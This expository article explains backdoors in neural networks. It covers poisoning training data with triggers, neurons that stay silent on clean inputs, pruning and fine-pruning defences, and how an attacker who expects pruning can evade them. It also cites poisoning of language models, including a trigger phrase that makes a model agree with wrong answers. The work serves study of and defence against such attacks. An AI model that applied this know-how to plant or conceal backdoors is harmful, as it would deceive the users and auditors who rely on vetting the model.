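# Backdoors in neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

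## Backdoors, neurons and silence on clean inputs

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that produces an attacker's chosen behaviour when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and leaves the network's other behaviour unchanged. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a few bright pixels in the corner of an image or a fixed phrase in a prompt. An input without the trigger is called a clean input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The network correctly rates a review that opens with "Brilliant" as positive, but rates it as negative when "Entirely" is added in front.

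In some backdoored networks, the response to the trigger depends on neurons that ordinary inputs never activate, and deleting those neurons removes the backdoor with little harm to the network. In others, the trigger works through neurons that the network also uses for ordinary inputs, so deletion either misses the backdoor or damages the network. This difference matters to anyone vetting a network that somebody else trained, because they usually have plenty of clean inputs but don't know what the trigger looks like.

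### How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its answers on a set of labelled examples come close to the labels, so anyone who can add examples to that set can teach the network an extra rule. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this in *BadNets* using MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and added the copies to the training set with false labels. A 3 with the bright corner might be labelled 7, for example. Only the corner distinguishes the 3s labelled 7 from the 3s labelled 3, so the network learns to use it. Gu and colleagues had checked beforehand that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit would trigger the rule by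 accident.

The single-pixel trigger was tested on all 90 pairs of true digit and false digit. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On triggered images, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

An attacker can backdoor a large language model by poisoning a tiny share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Attackers can also poison data without changing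 its labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these "clean-label" attacks in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning and says they usually require more poisoned examples.

A customer who receives such a network will normally test it on held-out data and accept it if its accuracy is high enough. This test cannot expose the backdoor because the test set contains only clean inputs. The attacker has trained the network to do well on those inputs, and the backdoor does not affect its answers to them, so testing on more clean data of the same kind does not help.

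The customer could try to guess the trigger. This would be feasible for a single bright pixel in a 28-by-28 image, which has only 784 possible positions. A phrase is much harder to guess. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which makes a small language model agree with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. The phrase takes up four tokens, which are the pieces of text the model reads. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and the customer does not know the length.

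### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe how a backdoored network behaves. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that it handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also needs high clean accuracy so that the network passes the customer's test.

Attack success is measured differently for different attacks, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable. When the attacker wants one particular answer, the success rate is how often the network gives that answer on triggered inputs. When any wrong answer will do, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones. A network that is right on 80% of clean signs and 20% of triggered signs scores 1 − 0.2/0.8, or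 75%. Clean accuracy can also mean different things. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger switched a model's output from English to German, and clean accuracy was the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English, regardless of the text's quality.

### What a unit computes

Inside the network, the basic element is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a fixed number b, the bias. In many networks it then replaces any negative result with zero:

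a = max(0, w·x + b)

The function max(0, z) is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and its output a is the neuron's activation. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. "Firing" is another word for active, and "silent" for dormant. A large negative bias makes a neuron likely to be silent, because the weighted sum of its inputs must exceed the bias's magnitude for the output to be above zero.

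Image networks mostly use filters, each of which applies one small set of weights at every position of the image and so produces a grid of activations. Here, "unit" means either a single neuron or a filter. A unit is clean-dormant if its activation is zero, or close to zero on average, over a given set of clean inputs.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit whose average output is exactly zero was silent on every input. A small nonzero average is weaker evidence of silence. A unit that outputs 10 on one image and 0 on the other 9,999 has an average of 0.001, and it may be doing something important on that one image. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that many recent language models have replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as SiLU. SiLU gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero, so exact silence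 is rare in those models, and positive and negative outputs can cancel in an average.

Pruning means deleting units from a trained network or, equivalently, fixing their output at zero. Researchers call this ablation when they do it to learn which behaviour depends on a component. Pruning a unit that outputs exactly zero on every clean test input cannot change the network's answers on those inputs.

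Fine-tuning, which here means further training of a finished network on clean data, may not correct units that stay silent on that data. Training changes each number according to how much a small nudge to it would change the error. If a unit's weighted sum is well below zero on some input, a small nudge to its weights or bias leaves its output at zero. Changing the outgoing weight, by which the next layer multiplies that output, also has no effect, because the weight multiplies zero. All of these numbers therefore get no correction from that input, and if the unit is silent on the whole fine-tuning set, they get none at all. They can still change, because some training recipes also shrink every weight a little at each step, and changes in earlier layers can make a silent unit active. Liu and colleagues give this lack of correction as the reason why fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor in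 place. Their remedy, fine-pruning, first deletes the units that are dormant on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest.

### Three meanings of silence

"This unit never fires" can mean that it never fires on a particular sample, on ordinary inputs in general, or on any input the network could receive. These claims are easy to confuse, and only the third, if true, would mean the unit is harmless.

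Silence on a sample means only that the neuron output zero on every input the tester ran. How strongly this suggests silence on other inputs depends on the sample, and a single input gives almost no evidence. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, show that a ReLU neuron with random starting weights, drawn symmetrically around zero, has a one-in-two chance of being silent on any given input. In trained language models, *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of the neurons silent on one example of a fact-recall task stayed silent across all the examples. Even for large samples, Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, labels such neurons "dead on" the sample and notes that the data may have missed the region of inputs where the neuron responds.

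Claiming that a unit is silent on nearly all ordinary inputs means generalizing from a sample, which can require a lot of data. For a layer of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs each, Kutomanov calculates that about two million samples guarantee, with 99% confidence, that every neuron's measured firing rate is within five percentage points of its true rate. The bound is cautious, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice. But a larger sample does not solve the main difficulty, which is that the attacker picked a trigger that ordinary inputs do not contain. A unit that responds only to "Quartz ledger:" could have a perfectly measured firing rate of practically zero on ordinary text and still fire every time the attacker types the phrase.

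A unit that is silent on every permitted input is unreachable. Counting cannot show this, so one needs an argument that covers all permitted inputs at once. In Rister and Rubin's geometric description, the inputs that silence a ReLU unit fill one side of a flat boundary, where w·x + b is zero or less. Unless all the unit's weights are zero, other inputs lie across the boundary and activate it. So a unit with nonzero weights that reads the input directly can be unreachable only because the permitted inputs have limits, for instance because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Researchers who verify networks mathematically call a unit "stable" if it stays inactive, or stays active, across a range of inputs, and *MUC-G4* (2025) uses this term. Proving stability for units deep inside a large network is a separate problem.

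The literature adds to the confusion by using "dead" for different kinds of silence. Rister and Rubin call a neuron dead if it is silent on the entire input domain. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) counts a neuron as dead if it becomes silent on the whole training set and remains so. The second definition would be a misleading test for a backdoor if the training set were poisoned, because the set would contain the trigger and the backdoor's neurons would fire on the trigger.

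Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, call a neuron dead if it never fired on their collection of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In the largest OPT language model they examined, with 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the neurons in some layers were dead. They leave open whether these neurons cannot fire at all or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. The second possibility is realistic, because among the neurons that did fire in the same model, they found 5,351 that respond almost exclusively to a handful of tokens, often variants of one word. A neuron that detected only a word or a backdoor trigger missing from the collection would have been counted as dead. Since silent neurons are common in networks that nobody has attacked, silence alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

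### Two units that clean data cannot tell apart

A small invented network, modelled on the digit experiment, makes the problem concrete. Two units, A and B, each add up the same four pixels in the bottom right corner of an image. Every pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A has a bias of −3 and B a bias of −5, so that with s for the sum of the four pixels

A = max(0, s − 3) and B = max(0, s − 5).

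In clean images, none of these four pixels exceeds 0.1, so s is at most 0.4. Before the ReLU, A is at most −2.6 and B is at most −4.6, so both output 0. The attacker's trigger sets all four pixels to 1, which raises s to 4. A then outputs 1, but B still outputs 0 because its value before the ReLU is −1.

Suppose A has an outgoing weight of 20 to the class "7". Suppose also that the rest of the network does not use the corner pixels, and that on a certain image of a 3 it gives a score of 9 to "3" and 2 to "7". The network outputs the class with the highest score.

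| Image of a 3 | Sum s | A | B | Score for "3" | Score for "7" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, corner as bright as it gets | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Three corner pixels at 1, one at 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| All four corner pixels at 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 7 |
| All four at 1, A deleted | 4 | deleted | 0 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

Neuron A is the entire backdoor. Deleting it restores the right answer on the triggered image and changes nothing on clean images, where it was adding 20 × 0. Near misses don't help a tester because, as the second row shows, A's output with three of the four pixels lit is the same as on a clean image.

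B is unreachable because the four pixels add up to at most 4, which keeps B at −1 or below. Its outgoing weight could be a million without affecting any answer. On clean data, though, both A and B output zero on every image, deleting either one leaves every score unchanged, and fine-tuning corrects neither. The values before the ReLU don't reliably show which units can fire, even though A comes closer to firing than B does. A third unit that adds up just two of the pixels, with a bias of −2.5, comes closer still, reaching −2.3 on clean images, but it can never fire because two pixels add up to at most 2.

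Telling A from B requires both their weights and the limit on pixel values. If the software accepted pixel values up to 2, B's weighted sum could reach 8 and B would output 3. This sum is easy to do by hand in a toy network, but in a real one most units take their inputs from other units, and the limits on those inputs are much harder to work out.

Gu and colleagues found units like unit A in a street-sign detector, but real backdoors need not take that form. A trace of the trigger in a network's weights also need not be what makes the attack succeed. Khilar could read a piece of the trigger phrase from the early-layer weights of 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoored language models, but resetting all the weights examined to their values before fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 0.97. For any backdoored network, it therefore matters where researchers found the response to the trigger,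 whether those units were clean-dormant and on which clean inputs, and how removing them affected the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

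## A street-sign detector with neurons that fire only on the sticker

The claim that a backdoor can sit in neurons that stay silent on clean inputs goes back to *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues first imagined an attacker who could redesign the network. This attacker would add a second network alongside it to detect the trigger, and a final step that switches to a false answer whenever the second network detects one. In practice the customer fixes the number of layers and neurons, so the attacker can choose only the weights. Training on poisoned data might get around this limit by building a small trigger detector inside the customer's network. If so, it should be possible to find the detector by inspecting the network.

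### Filters devoted to a bright corner

The researchers first looked for such neurons in the digit classifier, which has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. They trained it to read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 with a bright corner is read as a 4. The backdoored network's error rate on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. It gave the attacker's intended answer on all but 0.56% of triggered images.

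A first-layer filter reads pixels directly, so its weights can be drawn as a small picture. Gu and colleagues drew the first-layer filters of two backdoored networks, one trained on the single bright pixel and one on the pattern of pixels. In both, they found filters that seemed devoted to the trigger. They judged this by eye and didn't report how strongly these filters respond to clean digits or what happens when the filters are removed. Even a filter shaped like the trigger might respond to part of a pen stroke elsewhere in the image. They took the filters as a hint that deeper layers would represent the trigger in just a few neurons, and then looked for such neurons in a larger network.

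### Three stickers on a stop sign

The larger network finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. It is a Faster R-CNN, an object detector with three parts. Five convolutional layers extract features from the photograph, a second part proposes regions that might contain a sign, and a third part sorts each region into stop sign, speed-limit sign, warning sign or no sign. The third part sorts the regions using fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. The dataset contains 8,612 images of US signs.

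Gu and colleagues used three stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally pasted the stickers onto the lower part of the signs, scaling each sticker to the sign but not tilting it to match the sign's angle. For each sticker, they trained one network to read stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs and another to give any stickered sign a random wrong label.

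| Network | Clean signs read correctly | Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall clean accuracy would probably satisfy a customer. But on clean speed-limit signs, the bomb network's accuracy is 12 percentage points below that of the network without a backdoor, and a customer who knew what to expect for each type of sign might have noticed. The gap may have been an accident of training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg report a second set of results with their published code, which uses a slightly different implementation and split of the data. In those results, the backdoored networks correctly classified 82.1% to 84.1% of clean speed-limit signs, and the network without a backdoor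 correctly classified 83.3%.

The attack worked about as well the second time. The backdoored network classified 90.9% to 92.1% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A network trained without the backdoor made this mistake on fewer than 1.5% of them, so covering part of the sign does not by itself explain the errors. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

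### Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer

When Gu and colleagues visualized the sign networks' filters, they found none that seemed dedicated to detecting the sticker. They suggest this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles in the photographs. In the digit images, the trigger always had the same size and position, so one small patch of weights could match it. Early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into shapes. The sign networks may build a sticker detector in the same way.

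The last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, looked different. Gu and colleagues plotted its average activations over clean images, its average activations over stickered images, and the difference between the two. The plots come from a network trained to give stickered signs random wrong labels. With the yellow square as the trigger, such a network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of stickered ones. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of the stickered signs correctly.

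Three distinct groups of neurons stood out. Gu and colleagues write that these neurons are activated "if and only if the backdoor is present in the image" and that the sticker does not affect the other neurons in the layer. They do not say how many neurons each group contains. Their claim about the other neurons looks too strong. Their colour scale for the differences runs from about −20 to 40, so some averages apparently fell when the sticker was present.

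A year later, Liu and colleagues based a defence on this finding. They cited it as showing that triggers activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, and inferred that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. Whether the neurons are dormant on clean inputs and whether the backdoor depends on them are separate questions. The first experiment relevant to either was Gu and colleagues' adaptation of the network to another country's street signs.

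### Adapting the network to Swedish signs

Customers who download a trained network often adapt it to a related task. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who adapts the backdoored US detector to recognise Swedish signs, which come in five categories instead of three. The customer keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, widens the output layer to five categories and retrains the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

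The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of stickered ones. A network adapted in the same way from a US detector without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and the backdoor accounts for most of the 13.3-point drop in the backdoored one. Gu and colleagues re-examined the last convolutional layer and found that the neurons that had responded to the sticker on US signs also responded to it on Swedish signs.

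This is weaker evidence of persistence than it may seem, because the customer's training didn't change the convolutional layers, so the neurons in the last one give the same output for a given image as before. The check does show that these neurons respond to the sticker on signs the attacker never poisoned.

According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), backdoors remain effective when the customer freezes most layers, but the transfer-learning attacks known at the time failed when the customer retrained all of them. In an experiment in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), retraining a German-sign network on Belgian signs weakened a BadNets-style backdoor, as shown by the network's higher accuracy on triggered images.

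The frozen layers may also explain why the Swedish attack only partly succeeded. Suppose the three groups of neurons never fired on the clean Swedish training signs. Training does not correct the outgoing weights of silent neurons, so those weights would have stayed at or near their random starting values. A sticker would still make the neurons fire, but the new layers would not have learned to turn that signal into a particular answer. The signal would change the network's scores more or less at random, which would spoil some answers and not others.

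### Amplifying the neurons

An experiment that altered the neurons gives more direct evidence that they matter. Gu and colleagues reasoned that if the three groups carry the backdoor, making them respond more strongly should do more damage on stickered signs and little on clean ones. They multiplied the neurons' input weights in the US network by a factor k and then adapted each amplified network to Swedish signs as before.

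| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on stickered signs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, k = 1 (not amplified) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Amplifying the output of the three groups by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy on stickered signs by 16.5 points and clean accuracy by 6.6. (The 25% drop in the study's abstract fits these amplified networks, not the ordinary one.) So the three groups do affect the network's answers, and amplifying them makes the sticker more harmful. Gu and colleagues do not report amplifying a similar number of other neurons for comparison, which would have shown how much of the damage is specific to these three groups.

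The loss of clean accuracy is awkward for the claim that the neurons fire only on the sticker. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues specify that they multiplied both the weights and the biases by k. For a ReLU unit and any positive k,

max(0, k(w·x + b)) = k · max(0, w·x + b),

so a unit that was silent on an input before amplification is still silent on it afterwards. If the three groups had been silent on every clean Swedish sign, amplifying them could not have changed clean accuracy, apart from chance differences between one round of retraining and the next. But clean accuracy fell at every one of the six steps from k = 1 to k = 100, which looks too regular for chance. The likelier explanation is that some of these neurons fire on some clean Swedish signs.

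However, the 2017 text mentions multiplying only the weights, which could make a silent neuron fire. For example, a unit whose weighted inputs add up to 0.4 and whose bias is −3 outputs zero, but multiplying only its weights by 10 raises the sum to 4 and the output to 1. The two versions give identical accuracies, so they presumably describe the same experiment, and the later description is more specific. Even if the later description is right, the neurons might still be silent on clean US signs, which the attacker used to train the network.

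### What the averages leave open

The plots of US signs don't show whether the neurons ever fire on clean images, because they give only averages, which can hide occasional firing. Their colour scale for clean images goes up to about 50. A neuron that reached 50 on one clean image in a hundred and stayed silent on the rest would average 0.5, which would be hard to tell from zero on that scale. An auditor would want each neuron's highest activation on any clean image or, better, the whole distribution.

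In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) later examined image classifiers backdoored by 11 different attacks, including BadNets. In one layer of each network, they picked the 1% of neurons that mattered most on triggered images and compared the distributions of these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The activations were much higher on the triggered images, but they note that such neurons may also help to extract ordinary features. This is a weaker finding than neurons that fire only on the trigger, and it gives less reason to expect that one can delete the neurons without reducing accuracy on clean images.

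Comparing stickered signs with clean ones also cannot show that only the sticker activates the neurons. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the original trigger can activate the same backdoor in an image classifier.

It is also unclear how much of the backdoor the three groups account for. Gu and colleagues reported average activations for only one layer. The layers before it must detect the sticker's colours and edges, and the fully connected layers after it must turn the signal into a wrong label. Neurons that also process ordinary signs may do some of this. The sticker could also cause the wrong label through a route that bypasses the three groups, which the amplification experiment would not have revealed.

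A unit's preference for one kind of input is a poor guide to its importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which switching off single units suggested that highly selective ones were no more important to a network's accuracy than others, although a study of units selective for linguistic features found the opposite. To test whether the sign detector's backdoor depends on the neurons that are quiet on clean signs, Liu and colleagues deleted those neurons from their own copy of the network. The attack success rate fell from 98% to 35%, so part of the backdoor still worked.

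### Advice to inspect what validation never activates

Near the end of the 2017 paper, Gu and colleagues used their finding to suggest a way to vet networks. They expected backdoors to be hard to detect because it is hard to explain what a trained network does. But they thought people might be able to find the sections of a network that never activate during validation (the customer's test on held-out data) and inspect how those sections behave.

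They did not develop the idea, and the 2019 version omits it, discussing instead digital signatures for published models and other researchers' detection methods. It is still relevant to current systems, since Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors in dormant neurons of language-model agents and found that inspecting the weights often exposes them. However, the sticker neurons may fire on a few clean signs, as the amplification results suggest, so an auditor who takes "never" literally and searches only for neurons with no activity on clean inputs could miss them.

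## Pruning and retraining three backdoored networks

An auditor who finds units that clean inputs never activate may be able to remove a backdoor by deleting them, without working out what they do. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2018 on three backdoored networks they had trained themselves. They also tried fine-tuning, alone and combined with pruning, and tested all three defences against an attacker who expects pruning.

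In their scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a network and gets back the finished weights. The company is the attacker. It can poison the training data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand, but it never sees the customer's held-out validation data. The customer doesn't know whether the network contains a backdoor and wants to avoid training a replacement from scratch.

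### Sunglasses, noise and a Post-it note

The face network recognises 1,283 people. The attacker wants it to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, the trigger, as one chosen person. Liu and colleagues digitally added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 randomly selected people in the training set and labelled these images as the chosen person. The trained network identified 97.8% of clean faces correctly and identified every face with the sunglasses as the chosen person.

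The speech network recognises spoken digits. Its trigger is a fixed pattern of noise, which is meant to make the network classify each digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. Adding 300 falsely labelled recordings containing this noise to 3,000 clean ones produced a weaker backdoor than in the face network. Clean accuracy was 99%, but the attack success rate was 77%.

For the third network, they built their own copy of the street-sign detector in which Gu and colleagues had found neurons that respond to the sticker. They added a second version of each of the 6,889 training images, with a Post-it note on the sign and a random wrong label, so half the final training set was poisoned.

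For the sign attack, any wrong label counts as a success, and the attack success rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy on stickered signs to accuracy on clean ones. The sign network classified 84.9% of clean signs correctly and had an attack success rate of 99.1%, so it must have classified fewer than 1% of stickered signs correctly. The rate also includes errors that occur only because the sticker covers part of the sign. Gu and colleagues' honest detector, which classified 90.0% of clean signs and 82.0% of stickered ones correctly, would have a rate of about 9%. A defence that removed the sign backdoor completely might therefore still leave a rate of several per cent.

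### Deleting the quietest filters

The pruning defence works as follows:

1. Run the network on clean validation data and record the average activation of each unit.
2. Delete the unit with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again. Then do the same with the next lowest, and so on upward.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, so the units here are filters. They chose this layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, which gives each deletion a larger effect on the network's behaviour. The defence takes little compute because the customer only has to run the network, not train it.

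As they deleted more filters, they saw roughly three phases. At first, neither clean accuracy nor attack success changed, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated the deleted filters. Then they deleted filters that only the trigger activated, so attack success fell but clean accuracy did not. Finally, they deleted filters that clean inputs activated, and clean accuracy fell too.

The unused filters were pruned before the trigger's filters, which is a little surprising. Ranking by clean average should not separate the two kinds, just as it would not separate units B and A in the invented digit network. If the trigger's filters had been completely silent on clean data, some of them would probably have been pruned early, but attack success stayed high until most of the layer was gone. Perhaps the trigger's filters were not completely silent and had slightly higher clean averages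 than the unused ones. Or perhaps the backdoor had enough duplicate filters to survive the loss of many of them. The averages that Liu and colleagues published are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In all three networks, attack success dropped sharply after pruning removed between 68% and 82% of the filters, depending on the network. In a layer of 256 filters, the size of the speech network's last convolutional layer, that would be about 174 to 210 filters. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point. Other researchers had already found that they could prune a large share of the neurons in ordinary networks to reduce computation, so having this many dispensable filters does not in itself make a layer suspicious.

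The customer cannot see attack success drop, because measuring it requires the trigger. They can only watch clean accuracy and keep deleting until it suffers. When Liu and colleagues stopped after a fall of more than 4 percentage points, they got these results:

| Network | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% |
| Street signs | 98% | 35% |

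(The starting figures for faces and signs are about a point lower than those they give elsewhere.)

Pruning therefore removed the face backdoor and most of the speech backdoor. The result for signs is harder to interpret. If clean accuracy fell from 85% to 81%, a success rate of 35% means the pruned detector classified about 53% of stickered signs correctly. That is far better than the 1% before pruning, but a detector without a backdoor would do much better. Part of the sign backdoor must have worked without the deleted filters.

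Deleting the quiet filters changed what the networks did, so these results are better evidence than activation plots that the backdoors depended on those filters. They do not show that the filters were completely silent on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues confirmed that some units in the face and speech networks respond to the trigger and appear dormant on clean inputs, but like Gu and colleagues, they compared only average activations, which can hide occasional firing.

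### Why fine-tuning can miss a silent unit

A customer who can do some training might prefer to fine-tune the network on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of fine-tuning to neurons that stay silent on clean inputs. The derivatives used to update these neurons' weights are zero on clean data, so fine-tuning doesn't correct them.

Take a ReLU unit with output a = max(0, z), where z = w·x + b. The next layer multiplies a by an outgoing weight v and adds the result to a sum y. Let L be the network's error on one training input. Training changes each number in proportion to the derivative of L with respect to that number, which is also called its gradient. By the chain rule,

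∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂y) · a

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂a) · r

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · r · x

where r is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. When an input leaves the unit off, with z below zero, both a and r are 0 and so are all three gradients. If every input in the fine-tuning set leaves the unit off, the gradients are zero throughout, and w, b and v keep the values that the attacker gave them. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so this holds for a filter only if it is off at every position in every image.

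Unit A in the invented digit network has four pixel weights of 1, a bias of −3 and an outgoing weight of 20 to the score for "7". Training on a million clean images would not correct any of these numbers.

Suppose the customer had a single triggered image of a 3 with the correct label. The network assigns "7" a probability of almost 1. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the derivative of the error with respect to the score for "7" is therefore almost 1, which makes ∂L/∂a almost 20. At a learning rate of 0.01 (the factor that scales each training step), one step lowers the bias to about −3.2 and each pixel weight to about 0.8. The triggered corner now gives 4 × 0.8 − 3.2 = 0, so A practically stops responding to the trigger. One correctly labelled example would disable this backdoor, but the customer can't make one without knowing the trigger.

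Even for ReLU networks, one limit to the argument is weight decay, the gradual shrinking of all weights that some training recipes include, but it may be too slow to matter. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, weights shrink by about 5% in 10,000 steps. If A's bias does not shrink, A's output on the trigger falls from 1 to about 0.8 and its outgoing weight from 20 to about 19. A then still adds about 15 to the score for "7", and anything above 7 is enough to produce the false answer. Stronger decay or much longer training could eventually disable the backdoor.

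Changes in other layers are probably more important. A reads pixels directly, but filters in the last convolutional layer read the outputs of earlier filters, many of which clean images activate. Fine-tuning changes those earlier filters, which can make a silent filter active on clean images, so that further training can correct it. The trigger may also stop activating the filter, because the earlier layers now pass it a different pattern. Even if the filter still responds to the trigger as before, later layers may have raised the score of the right answer enough to outweigh it.

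Finally, the argument strictly applies only to units that are off for every fine-tuning input. If a unit is quiet only on average, each clean image that activates it still corrects it. Liu and colleagues choose units by their average activation, and in one passage they describe the gradients as close to zero rather than exactly zero.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning compared

Fine-pruning combines the two defences. Pruning should remove the units that fine-tuning cannot correct, and fine-tuning should repair any damage that pruning does to clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared the combination with fine-tuning alone:

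| Network | Measure | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Clean accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Faces | Attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Speech | Attack success | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Street signs | Clean accuracy | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| Street signs | Attack success | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

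Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning on every network and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It was also quick, since fine-tuning took minutes on their hardware, whereas training a network like the speech one from scratch can take days. For the sign detector, most of the improvement came from pruning, which alone had reduced attack success to 35%. The fine-pruned detector classified about 62% of stickered signs correctly, compared with about 7% for the detector they only fine-tuned.

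The results for fine-tuning alone fit the zero-gradient argument less well. If the backdoors had depended on units that clean data never activated, and nothing else had changed, fine-tuning should have left all three in place. Fine-tuning left the sign backdoor almost intact, but it cut attack success on speech by nearly half and removed the face backdoor completely. Pruning had also removed the face backdoor, so quiet filters did matter in that network. Perhaps those filters fired on some clean faces, or changes in other layers stopped the trigger from activating them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning works on some networks but don't explain why it worked on the face network.

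Later research suggests that the effect of fine-tuning also depends on how many mistakes the network makes on the clean data. In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that defences based on fine-tuning often worked better when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images than when the attacker had poisoned 5%. With 5% poisoned, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed its average activations. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and the activations changed much more. This is consistent with the gradients above, because ∂L/∂a is close to zero when a network is already right and confident, so even units that fire on clean inputs hardly change.

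This cannot fully explain the results for the three 2018 networks, because the sign network made by far the most mistakes on clean test data, yet fine-tuning affected its backdoor the least. The sign network's trigger units may have been less active on clean inputs than those of the other two, but nobody has published the measurements that would show this.

Other researchers have also found that plain fine-tuning often leaves backdoors in place, but not all of them attribute this to silent units. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, describes a study in which fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights. The researchers suspect that the attacker's training leaves the network in a local minimum, a solution that small steps cannot improve, and that fine-tuning never gets out of it. If so, a backdoor could survive even in units that fire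 all the time.

### An attacker who expects pruning

Pruning protects the customer only if the units that respond to the trigger are less active on clean data than those required for the network's ordinary task. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can prevent this by placing the trigger response in units that clean inputs also activate.

In the face network prepared in this way, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both kinds of input activated the same remaining units. In the speech and sign networks, only between 3% and 15% of the layer's units were active. An auditor who listed the units that were dormant on clean inputs would find many, but none would be involved in the backdoor. They would act as decoys, because a customer who prunes the least active units first would delete them before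 any units the backdoor uses.

Deleting the decoys does not weaken the backdoor, and further deletions reduce clean accuracy before or along with attack success. On faces, clean accuracy fell below 23% before attack success began to drop. On speech, the two fell together, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with about 4% for the unprepared network. On signs, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

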